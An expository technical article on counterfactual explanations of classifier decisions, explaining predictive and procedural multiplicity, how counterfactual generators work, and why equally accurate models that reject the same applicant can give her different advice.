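# Counterfactual explanations and hidden disagreement between models that make the same prediction

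## Classifiers, counterfactuals and equally accurate models

A counterfactual explanation of a model's decision describes what would have to be different about a case for the model to decide otherwise. Suppose a bank has two models for screening loan applications that are equally accurate on past loans, and both reject the same applicant. One would have accepted her if her income were higher, while the other gives income little weight and would have accepted her if she had more savings. The two rejections alone don't reveal this difference, but she has to know which model the bank uses before she can tell whether to look for better-paid work or save more. Jabbari (2026) makes the general point in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* that the changes that would help a rejected person can depend on which of several similarly accurate models the decision-maker selects. It is less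 clear how much we can learn about the models from such a difference, and whether knowing about it helps anyone choose between them.

### Scores, labels and boundaries

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as approve or reject. The input is a list of features, which are recorded facts about the case. For example, RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess an inmate's risk of reoffending, takes 43 features, including age at first criminal activity and level of education. Many classifiers compute a score and then use a threshold to turn it into a label. In Jabbari's setting, the score lies between 0 and 1, and a high enough score means approval. RisCanvi uses more than one threshold to sort inmates into low, medium and high risk (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk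 Assessment*).

Each input can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the label changes. In a model with only two features, income and savings, the space is a flat chart with income on the horizontal axis and savings on the vertical axis. If the model's score is a weighted sum of the two, the boundary is a straight line. A steep line separates applicants mainly by income, while a flat one separates them mainly by savings. Neural networks and other flexible models can produce curved boundaries.

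Developers estimate a classifier's accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, on a test set of examples they did not use in training. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalls a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency that aimed to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra. The project used 25,000 compounds to build the model and 5,000 to test it, and a decision tree reached 95% accuracy both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. A test set gives only an estimate of accuracy because, as Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out in *Model Multiplicity*, developers cannot check a model on every applicant it might assess. Black and colleagues also treat accuracies as equal when the difference doesn't matter in practice, as with 97.8989% and 97.8990%.

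### What a counterfactual is for

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation gives the feature values that led to the model's score and other values that would have led to a different score, with everything else constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which requires a measure of distance between inputs and a way to search for the nearest input that produces the different score.

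Such a statement ties the decision to facts about the applicant, and the bank can give it without describing the model's internal workings. However, it describes how the model behaves, which may not match how the world works. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, because the person would not trust them without it, even though astrology is no guide to character. Similarly, a higher income may change the label the bank's model assigns without making the applicant more likely to repay.

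*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) distinguishes two main uses of counterfactuals. One is to understand the model's decision boundary near a particular input. The other is to advise people on changes they can make to obtain a better decision, which the literature calls recourse. A counterfactual can serve one use but not the other. For example, knowing that an applicant would have succeeded if she were three years younger helps us understand the boundary, but she can't use it as advice.

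A single model usually has more than one counterfactual for the same person. Pawelczyk and colleagues reproduce a stylised case in which an applicant whom a model denied credit could reverse the decision by going from five credit cards to three, cutting her debt from \$3,250 to \$1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. So if the explanations for two models recommend different changes, either change might still reverse both models' decisions, and whoever produced the explanations may have picked a different one for each model.

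Feature attribution, the main alternative to counterfactuals, divides a model's score for one input among the features, giving each a positive or negative share. SHAP and LIME are widely used methods. When the score is a weighted sum, a feature's SHAP share is its weight times its value minus the average value (Thackshanaramana, 2026, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*). For example, if a model adds 0.02 to the score for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £30,000 when the average is £40,000, her income's share is 0.02 × (30 − 40) = −0.2. This is how far her income pulled her score below the average. She can't work out from it what income she would need, because that also depends on the threshold and her other features. If two models differ only in their thresholds, their attributions are the same but their counterfactuals differ.

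### Breiman's question

Equally accurate models, like the two assumed in the opening example, are common. Breiman illustrated this with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of variables. An analyst who has 30 variables and wants the best equation using only five must choose among about 140,000 sets of five. Analysts usually keep the equation with the lowest error, but many others generally have errors within 1% of it. Breiman wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He asked, "Which one is better?", since each implies that different variables are important.

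Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. It occurs in other kinds of model too. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

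Breiman was criticizing analysts who read a fitted model as a description of nature. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, spells out the implication that such analysts could not determine which model generated the data. The loan applicant's position is somewhat different, because the bank's model decides her case whether or not it reflects the real causes of default. A correct counterfactual for that model remains correct even if a rival model exists, but the rival weakens the bank's justification for using its own. If the bank chose its model only for its accuracy, it had an equally good reason to choose another model that would have led to different advice.

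*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) formally defines the collection of good models as the Rashomon set. The definition uses a family of models, a loss that measures how bad a model's errors are, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the family whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. For example, if the loss is the error rate, the reference model errs on 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family that errs on at most 21%. Singh and Castillo use the best model in the family as the reference. They note that listing the whole set is generally intractable, except for some simple families such as sparse decision trees, so researchers often sample from it or search it for models with a property they want.

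The set also depends on what counts as a good model. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) object that most definitions compare models on loss alone. They propose that models in the set should perform similarly on every measure that matters to the selection. A bank that also cares about equal error rates between groups would then have fewer models to choose from.

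### Equal accuracy with different labels

Equally accurate models can make their errors on different people. When they give different labels to some of the same inputs, this is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures of it. Both use a baseline model $h_0$, the one the bank would normally deploy, and the set $S$ of competing models whose error rate is within ε of the baseline's.

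Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competitor gives a different label from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that would change if the bank replaced the baseline with a single competitor. For $n$ people with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S}\mathbb{1}\{h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\}$$

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h\in S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\}$$

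The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. The formulas differ only in the position of the maximum. For ambiguity, a different competitor may change each person's label, while for discrepancy one competitor must produce all the changes. Discrepancy therefore cannot exceed ambiguity.

Marx and colleagues give a small example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features. The correct label is positive when exactly one of the features is present. No straight line separates the positives from the negatives, so the best a linear classifier can do is 75 right out of 100. Four classifiers, here A to D, manage it:

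| Feature values | People | Correct label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
| 0, 1 | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| 1, 0 | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| 1, 1 | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |

Let A be the baseline. Replacing it with B changes the labels of the last two groups, 50 people in all. Replacing it with C or D also changes 50 labels, so discrepancy is 50%. But each of the four groups gets a different label under at least one replacement, so everyone's label depends on the choice of model and ambiguity is 100%.

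Accuracy limits how much the models can disagree. With two possible labels, two models can differ on a person only if one of them is wrong about that person. Discrepancy is therefore at most the sum of their error rates, which is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. In the example, this limit is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%, so the discrepancy is as high as the models' accuracy allows.

On real data, models can disagree much less than the limit allows. Marx and colleagues predicted rearrest among people scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in US courts. Their baseline model misclassified 32.7% of the training data, which allows a discrepancy of up to 66.4% with a tolerance of one point. They found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. These figures are worst cases from a deliberate search through all linear classifiers. When they instead compared 1,100 models from a standard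 fitting procedure, discrepancy was 7% and ambiguity 10%, so the measured disagreement depends a good deal on how thoroughly one searches. Singh and Castillo studied 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons and found that similarly accurate models agreed substantially more than in the theoretical worst case. They concluded that the existence of many good models does not necessarily mean severe predictive multiplicity.

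The issue is whether an equally valid model could have given a different label, as *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) stresses. This is separate from whether the label is correct, since a correct label can still depend on which model the developer happened to train.

### The same label on different grounds

The applicant whom both models reject doesn't count toward ambiguity or discrepancy, because both models give her the same label. Her case falls under what Black and colleagues call procedural multiplicity, in which equally accurate models have different decision surfaces and so combine features differently to reach a label. Predictive multiplicity is strictly a special case, because models that label an input differently must have different surfaces, but Black and colleagues mostly use the broader term for differences that don't appear in the labels on the available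 data. They cite two credit-scoring models that label every point in a dataset identically, though the explanation of one is based on gender and the explanation of the other on income and tax payments. Marx and colleagues illustrate the geometry with two lines that divide the training points identically but have different slopes, so a different feature matters most for each line.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower term, decision-basis multiplicity, for models that give an input the same label based on different features. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time, and found that larger Rashomon sets did not necessarily show more conflicting labels or less similar attributions. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how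 differently they behave. The researchers caution that their attributions show differences in the features associated with a label and do not give a causal account of the computation inside the network.

### Three kinds of agreement

"These models agree" can mean at least three things, and the differences matter a great deal for explanations.

Equal accuracy is the weakest. Classifiers A and B in the table are equally accurate and give different labels to half the people.

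Giving the same labels on a test set is a much stronger condition than having the same accuracy. Thackshanaramana calls two models prediction-equivalent on a dataset when they give the same label to every input in it. But a dataset covers very little of the space of possible inputs. If each of RisCanvi's 43 features could take only two values, there would still be about 8.8 trillion possible inputs, and Singh and Castillo's data has only 17,542 releases. A counterfactual is an altered input, often one that nobody has checked, so two models that agree on the whole test set may still disagree about it.

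If two models give the same label to every possible input, they have the same decision boundary, and any change to an input that alters one model's label also alters the other's. Black and colleagues observe that models with different decision boundaries must disagree on some possible input, even if no such input is in the data.

The models in the opening example are equally accurate and give one applicant the same label, but this doesn't establish that they agree on a test set or on every input. Agreement is easy to check on a test set but can be hard to check throughout a region of inputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) shows this for neural networks built from ReLU units, a common design whose output is made of flat pieces. It proves that deciding whether two such networks give the same top label throughout a region is coNP-complete. A single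 input with different labels disproves agreement and can be checked quickly, but proving agreement requires ruling out every such input, and no known method does that efficiently for all networks.

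## How counterfactual explanations are generated

A generator is an algorithm that searches for counterfactuals. Its results depend on the model, and also on how the generator measures distance and which changes it allows.

Suppose a model approves applicants when $2a + b$ is at least 10, and an applicant has $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. Her score of 7 is three points short. If the generator minimises straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the best move is at right angles to the boundary and raises $a$ by twice as much as $b$. If it minimises the sum of absolute changes (Manhattan distance), it should change only $a$, because each unit of $a$ adds two points to the score and each unit of $b$ adds only one. If she can't change $a$, she has to make up all three points by raising $b$.

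| Rule | Counterfactual $(a, b)$ | Euclidean distance | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Euclidean distance | (3.2, 3.6) | 1.34 | 1.8 |
| Smallest sum of absolute changes | (3.5, 3) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $a$ held fixed | (2, 6) | 3 | 3 |

The model approves all three points, so all three are correct counterfactuals for the same model and person. But the advice differs: raise both features, only $a$, or only $b$. Anyone who saw (3.5, 3) and (2, 6) without knowing the rules that produced them could easily mistake them for explanations of two different models.

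### The objective and the search

The formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed is still the basis of most generators:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the candidate counterfactual, $f(x')$ is the model's score for the candidate and $y'$ is the target score. The first term is a loss that is zero at the target score and grows as the candidate's score moves away from it. The second term is the distance between the candidate and the original. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much missing the target score matters compared with distance. In practice, the generator finds the best candidate for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the candidate's score is close enough to $y'$.

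An optimiser generates a counterfactual explanation by adjusting the input while the model's weights stay fixed. The search is similar to training a neural network, except that training adjusts the weights and keeps the examples fixed.

For the applicant above, with $\lambda = 1$ and squared Euclidean distance, the objective is $(2a+b-10)^2 + (a-2)^2 + (b-3)^2$. If the search starts at her own input, one step of gradient descent goes as follows:

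1. Compute the objective at (2, 3). The score is 7, so the loss is 9, and the distance is 0.
2. Compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the objective changes with each feature. It is −12 for $a$ and −6 for $b$, so raising either feature lowers the objective, and $a$ has twice the effect.
3. Move against the gradient. With a step size of 0.05, $a$ rises by 0.6 and $b$ by 0.3, which gives (2.6, 3.3).
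4. Compute the objective again. The score is now 8.5, the loss has fallen to 2.25 and the distance has risen to 0.45, for a total of 2.7.

The next step, to (2.84, 3.42), is smaller because the distance term now pulls the candidate back towards the original input. The search settles at (3, 3.5), where the score is 9.5 and the model still rejects her. With $\lambda = 1$, the last half point isn't worth the extra distance. In this example the shortfall is $3/(5\lambda+1)$, which is about 0.06 for $\lambda = 10$ and 0.006 for $\lambda = 100$. As $\lambda$ grows, the candidate approaches (3.2, 3.6) but never reaches it, so the generator has to aim slightly past the threshold to return an input that the model approves.

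This objective has only one minimum, but a neural network's objective can have several, and gradient descent may stop at one that is not the lowest. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other results as additional counterfactuals. This method can give different counterfactuals for different random seeds.

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) describe the typical objective in the same general form, a loss plus a penalty that encourages some desired property, and note that most variants still rely on gradient descent. Some models, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient. For these, a generator can use methods that only query the model, such as evolutionary algorithms. It can also sample points at growing distances from the input until the model labels one differently,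 which is the basis of Growing Spheres.

### The choice of distance

A distance that adds up raw changes depends on the units. A change of 1,000 in income, for example, would count a thousand times as much as one more credit card. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of a feature is the median distance between its values and their median. For incomes of 20, 30, 35, 40 and 90 thousand, the median is 35, the distances from it are 15, 5, 0, 5 and 55, and the MAD is 5 thousand. The income of 90 thousand has little influence on the MAD. A change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot between people.

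These weights can change which counterfactual is nearest. If the MAD of $b$ is four times that of $a$, then (2, 6) becomes the nearest counterfactual in the example, even though nothing prevents $a$ from changing. If it is exactly twice that of $a$, every boundary point between (3.5, 3) and (2, 6) is equally near, and the generator picks among them arbitrarily.

Wachter and colleagues tried three distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. For one student with a below-average prediction, the results were:

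| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (original input) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes in raw units | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, each divided by the feature's standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, each divided by the feature's MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so a change to an impossible grade average of 8.4 is small in raw distance. In the last row, only the exam score changes, which fits the way minimizing Manhattan distance tends to leave many features unchanged.

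The search also produced nonsensical values for race, such as 0.3 and −1.0, because it treated race as a continuous number even though it was coded as 0 or 1. The researchers then ran the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the closer result.

### Exact solvers

Gradient search can't prove that no closer counterfactual exists, but for some kinds of model a solver can. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, survey methods of this sort that use the model's internal form. For a linear classifier, they replace the loss with a constraint on the label, so the task is to find the closest point on the required side of the boundary. This is a linear program with weighted Manhattan distance and a convex quadratic program with Euclidean distance, and standard software solves both efficiently. If features can take only whole values,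 the task becomes an integer program, which can take very long to solve in the worst case. Some models with curved boundaries lead to non-convex problems, for which Artelt and Hammer mostly use approximations.

Counterfactuals are also easy to find for a single decision tree. The tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether income exceeds £40,000, which divide the inputs into box-shaped regions, each with a single label. A generator can find the nearest point in every box with the wanted label and keep the closest. This becomes impractical for an ensemble that adds up the scores of many trees, because the trees' boxes overlap in a huge number of combinations. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, instead translate a tree ensemble into logical constraints for a MaxSAT solver, which searches for an assignment that satisfies all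 the mandatory constraints and maximises the total weight of the optional ones it satisfies. For ReLU networks they use mixed-integer programming.

Proving that a counterfactual is the closest one is harder than checking that it changes the label. For classifiers written as formulas over yes-or-no features, Amgoud and Cooper show in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) that checking whether a proposed change alters the label takes time proportional to the number of features. Checking that no closer change would alter the label is coNP-complete, as is proving that two ReLU networks agree throughout a region.

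Even a complete search can leave many counterfactuals to choose from. Ignatiev and colleagues studied 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles for 21 datasets. For each prediction, they tried to list every counterfactual that changes the fewest possible features. They counted inputs that fall between the same thresholds as one, since the trees treat them identically. The search hit a five-minute limit in 428 cases. In the others it found between 1 and 17,697 equally close counterfactuals, with a median of 19. A distance that also measures the size of each change would produce fewer ties, but when distance is only the number of changed features, even an exact solver can leave a choice to make.

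### Several counterfactuals at once

If there are many ways to change a decision, a generator can present a varied selection. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a widely used method for this, DiCE. It searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ together by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{loss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

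The first two terms serve the same purpose as in the earlier objective, and the third rewards variety. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$ from each other, the determinant is $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. In the running example, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes, (3.2, 3.6) and (3.5, 3) are 0.9 apart, which gives a determinant of 0.72. The pair (3.5, 3) and (2, 6) are 4.5 apart, which gives 0.97. The second pair offers more choice, but (2, 6) is further from the applicant, so the ratio of $\lambda_2$ to $\lambda_1$ determines which pair is preferred.

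Mothilal and colleagues also changed the loss. If the wanted score is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, a squared loss keeps pushing the candidate towards 1 after the label has changed. Their hinge loss drops to zero once the model's probability for the wanted label reaches about 0.73. This probably matters in practice. When Ignatiev and colleagues tested generators on their tree ensembles, an implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method that asked for a probability of 1 changed 20.6 features on average, while DiCE changed 2.3. The two programs also search differently, so the loss may account for only part of the gap.

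Users of DiCE can limit a feature's range or list the features that may change. Otherwise, the search changes each feature independently and may suggest, for example, that someone earn a higher degree and become younger. Mothilal and colleagues propose filtering out such suggestions with rules about cause and effect.

### Staying close to real data

Pawelczyk and colleagues divide generators into two groups. They define a *sparse* counterfactual as the point with the wanted label that is closest to the input, usually by Manhattan or Euclidean distance. The name is a little misleading, because (3.2, 3.6) is sparse in this sense although it changes both features. A *data-supported* counterfactual is the closest point with the wanted label that also has a positive probability under the data distribution.

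Suppose that in real applications $b$ is always one more than $a$. The nearest data-supported counterfactual is then (3, 4), at a Euclidean distance of 1.41 instead of 1.34. Requiring data support can never make the distance smaller, because it only removes candidates. Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive an upper limit of twice the sparse distance for a search with a perfect model of the data. This limit does not follow from the two definitions alone. If the boundary runs just beyond the applicant's group and all the real cases on the other side are far away, the data-supported counterfactual is far away too.

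Their experiments include a 36-year-old borrower who had been 30–59 days late with a payment three times and more than 90 days late four times, but never 60–89 days late. Growing Spheres recommended 2.77 payments that were 30–59 days late and −0.13 real-estate loans. An integer-programming method for linear models used whole numbers, but recommended one fewer payment that was 30–59 days late and two more that were 60–89 days late. Each of those values is possible by itself, but the combination makes little sense as advice. The data-supported method recommended no late payments of any kind and a slightly higher income, which is a much bigger change but describes someone a bank might lend to.

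Nobody knows the true distribution of the data, so a generator must approximate it. Pawelczyk and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder turns a code back into an input. The generator searches for a code that decodes to an input close to the original but with the desired label. Since the decoder has learned to produce inputs like those in the data, most codes give realistic combinations of features.

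Artelt and Hammer describe two alternatives. One keeps the ordinary search but penalizes candidates that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, because poor reconstruction suggests that a candidate is unlike the data. The other links similar training examples into a network and looks for the shortest path from the applicant to an example with the desired label. The counterfactual is then a real case, and the examples along the path can serve as intermediate goals.

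### Criteria that pull apart

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several criteria. The table applies five of them to the running example.

| Criterion | What it requires | Points that do well |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the counterfactual the wanted label | All except (3, 3.5), where the search with $\lambda = 1$ stopped |
| Proximity | The distance from the input is small | (3.2, 3.6) or (3.5, 3), depending on the distance |
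| Sparsity | Few features change | (3.5, 3) and (2, 6) |
| Plausibility | The counterfactual resembles real data | (3, 4), if $b$ is always one more than $a$ |
| Actionability | The person can make the change | (2, 6), if she cannot change $a$ |

No point does well on all five. With some constraints, no counterfactual exists. For example, if she cannot change $a$ and $b$ cannot exceed 5, the highest score she can reach is 9, which is too low to change the prediction.

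Plausibility has more than one definition. Pawelczyk and colleagues count a counterfactual as plausible if it could occur in the data, whereas Altmeyer and colleagues require it to resemble real cases with the desired label. Under this second, stricter definition, a rejected loan applicant who follows the advice should end up resembling people who repaid their loans, not just any applicants.

Plausibility can also conflict with the aim of understanding the model. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the data. A generator can find plausible counterfactuals for a model even when very implausible changes would also alter its prediction, so someone who sees only the plausible ones will think the model is better than it is. Their remedy is to generate counterfactuals during training and penalise the model when they look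 unlike real cases. This reduced the counterfactuals' implausibility by up to 90%. It also reduced the size of the change needed for valid counterfactuals that leave protected features alone by 19% on average. However, the method produces a different model, so it doesn't help explain one that a bank already uses.

### Images and text

A search over an image's thousands of pixel values can often find a change that alters the classifier's label but is too faint for people to notice. Such adversarial examples satisfy the Wachter objective very well because they are valid and extremely close to the original, but they explain little to a person. Counterfactual methods for images therefore often search over the codes of an autoencoder or another generative model, as with the loan data above. A small change in the code might add a smile or change the shape of an object, and the decoder turns the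 new code into a complete image. The result depends on the generative model as well as the classifier, so if the classifier relies on a faint texture that the decoder cannot reproduce, the search will not reveal it.

Small gradient steps can't be applied directly to words, because there is nothing halfway between "loved" and "hated". *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares several methods that address this problem. HotFlip uses the classifier's gradient to estimate how much each possible word replacement would change the score, then searches through combinations of the most promising ones. CLOSS adds a language model that first proposes replacements that fit the sentence. One version also adjusts the sentence's embedding, the numbers that represent the text inside the network, before the language model turns it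 back into words. Polyjuice and FIZLE have a language model rewrite the whole sentence.

McAleese and Keane tested these methods on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, one of film reviews and one of questions paired with sentences that may answer them. CLOSS, in a version without the embedding step, changed the label for 96% of the reviews and 99% of the questions. The simpler version of FIZLE, which prompted GPT-4 Turbo, changed it for 88% of the reviews and only 42% of the questions, although its sentences were more natural by a standard measure. Current language models are far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, so FIZLE's exact rates are out of date. But a language model that rewrites a sentence without running the classifier can still only guess what will change the label. Running the classifier on each rewrite shows which ones failed.

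### Properties no generator can combine

Better engineering can ease some of these conflicts, but others are a matter of logic. Amgoud and Cooper state nine desirable properties as axioms and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible for any generator that has to work for every classifier. They assume that each feature has a finite number of possible values, and they treat an explanation as a set of feature values. Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

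| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the answer is the cinema. "If it had been hot" is a strong explanation, because no hot day leads to the cinema. "If the friend had preferred skiing" is weaker, because it holds only if the temperature stays the same. It changes the answer on a freezing day but not on a mild one.

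No generator can always return an explanation (Success), include only values the input doesn't already have (Novelty), and guarantee a different label whatever happens to the other features (Strong Validity). For example, suppose a classifier gives a positive label only when exactly one of two features is present, and the input has neither. Adding the first feature changes the label only if the second stays absent, and vice versa. Adding both leaves the label negative. Since no set of new values guarantees a change, the generator must either return nothing or give up Novelty or Strong Validity.

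Almost all existing generators drop the guarantee and satisfy only Weak Validity, which requires the label to change when everything the explanation doesn't mention stays the same. Ignatiev and colleagues keep the guarantee but drop Novelty, by also stating which existing values must not change. For the input with neither feature, an explanation of this kind would be "add the first feature and keep the second absent". Their algorithm first finds a minimal set of features whose change can alter the label, then works out which of the remaining features can vary freely without undoing the result. In their tests, an average of 58% of the features could vary freely for tree ensembles, but only 17% for ReLU networks. More than a fifth of the explanations for the networks covered only a single point.

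Another impossible combination of requirements concerns general advice. A bank might want to give everyone it rejects the same explanation (Equivalence), always provide one, never leave it empty, and mention only values the applicant lacks. In the two-feature classifier, the negative inputs are the one with both features and the one with neither. Every possible value appears in one of these two inputs, so a shared explanation cannot mention any value that both lack.

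Explanations of the form "if it had not been freezing" run into a similar problem. They are short because they don't list the alternatives, and Amgoud and Cooper think they suit people better for that reason. But the label has to change under every alternative, and sometimes no explanation meets that condition. None does for the friend who likes reading on a freezing day, because the label would still be the cinema if the day were mild, if the friend preferred climbing, or if the day were mild and the friend preferred skiing.

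Amgoud and Cooper prove that a generator satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it ranks all possible sets of changes, places the ones that work above the rest, and returns whatever ranks highest. Any ranking that does this is allowed. If $a$ and $b$ could take only multiples of 0.1 up to some maximum, generators that return (3.2, 3.6), (3.5, 3) and (2, 6) could all satisfy these three axioms. Proximity and plausibility, which are not among the nine axioms, are further grounds for choosing one ranking over another, and the person who sets up the generator has to decide how much each should count.

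## What it means to agree on a prediction and differ in the counterfactual

A generator's settings can change its counterfactuals for a single model, so anyone comparing two models has to use the same generator for both. In *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) proposed such a comparison for cases like a bank that has refitted its model on new data and wants to know what changed. After a small update, the old and new models may label few or no applicants differently, even if the new model decides by a different rule. Artelt and colleagues therefore take inputs that both models label correctly, generate a counterfactual for each model, and compare the two counterfactuals.

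The same comparison works for any two classifiers, whether or not one is an update of the other. The shared label doesn't have to be correct. A bank rarely learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, so it usually knows only that both models reject her.

Artelt and colleagues assume that each model has one counterfactual per input, with the algorithm breaking ties by a rule if necessary. Ties can be common, so it is safer to compare sets of counterfactuals. Amgoud and Cooper define a counterfactual explainer as a function that takes a classifier and an input and returns a set of explanations. Two models show counterfactual disagreement on an input if they give it the same label but the same explainer returns different sets for them.

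### Two rules that agree on everyone tested

Suppose model 1 approves an applicant if her income is at least 4, and model 2 approves her if her savings are at least 4, with both amounts in tens of thousands of pounds. Both models reject an applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2, or (3, 2). Her nearest counterfactual is (4, 2) for model 1 and (3, 4) for model 2. Model 2 would still reject her at (4, 2) because her savings are too low, and model 1 would still reject her at (3, 4) because her income is too low.

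Now suppose that income and savings are either both below 4 or both at least 4 for everyone in the test set.

| Income | Savings | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cases in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Below 4 | Reject | Reject | Yes |
| Below 4 | 4 or more | Reject | Approve | None |
| 4 or more | Below 4 | Approve | Reject | None |
| 4 or more | 4 or more | Approve | Approve | Yes |

The models give the same label to every applicant in the test set. They therefore match on accuracy, on error rate within each group, and on any other measure that depends only on those labels. Both counterfactuals lie in the two rows without cases, where the models disagree.

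### Why different counterfactuals imply different labels

The models in the example disagree about both counterfactuals. A counterfactual is exact if it is at the smallest possible distance from the input. In general, if two models have different sets of exact counterfactuals for the same input, with the same distance measure and constraints, they must give different labels to at least one point in those sets.

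To prove this, let $f$ and $g$ be two classifiers that both reject an applicant $x$. Let $C$ be the set of inputs that the constraints allow and $d$ the distance. For $f$, the smallest distance at which it approves an allowed input, and the set of exact counterfactuals at that distance, are

$$m_f=\min\{d(x,z): z\in C,\ f(z)=\text{approve}\}$$

$$E_f=\{z\in C: f(z)=\text{approve},\ d(x,z)=m_f\}$$

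and $m_g$ and $E_g$ are the same quantities for $g$.

Suppose one model's smallest distance is less than the other's, say $m_f < m_g$. Take any $z$ in $E_f$, which $f$ approves. If $g$ also approved $z$, it would have an allowed counterfactual at distance $m_f$, but its nearest one is at the larger distance $m_g$. So $g$ rejects $z$.

If the distances are equal but the sets differ, some point $z$ is in one set and not the other. Suppose $z$ is in $E_f$. Then $z$ is an allowed input at distance $m_g$ from the applicant, so it would also be in $E_g$ if $g$ approved it. Since $z$ is not in $E_g$, $g$ rejects it although $f$ approves it.

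The argument still works if one model has no allowed counterfactual, because its smallest distance then counts as infinite. But if a model has allowed counterfactuals, there must be a nearest one. A model that approves incomes strictly above 4 has no nearest approved income, since 4.1, 4.01, 4.001 and so on keep getting closer to 4. In practice, incomes come in whole pounds or pennies, so there is a nearest approved income.

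When the distances are unequal, the proof guarantees only that the models disagree about the nearer counterfactual. In the loan example the distances are 1 and 2, so model 2 had to reject (4, 2). Model 1 also rejects (3, 4), but the proof doesn't require it to. If model 2 instead approved anyone with an income of at least 7, its counterfactual would be (7, 2), which model 1 also approves. The two models would then disagree about incomes of at least 4 but below 7, a range that includes (4, 2) but not (7, 2).

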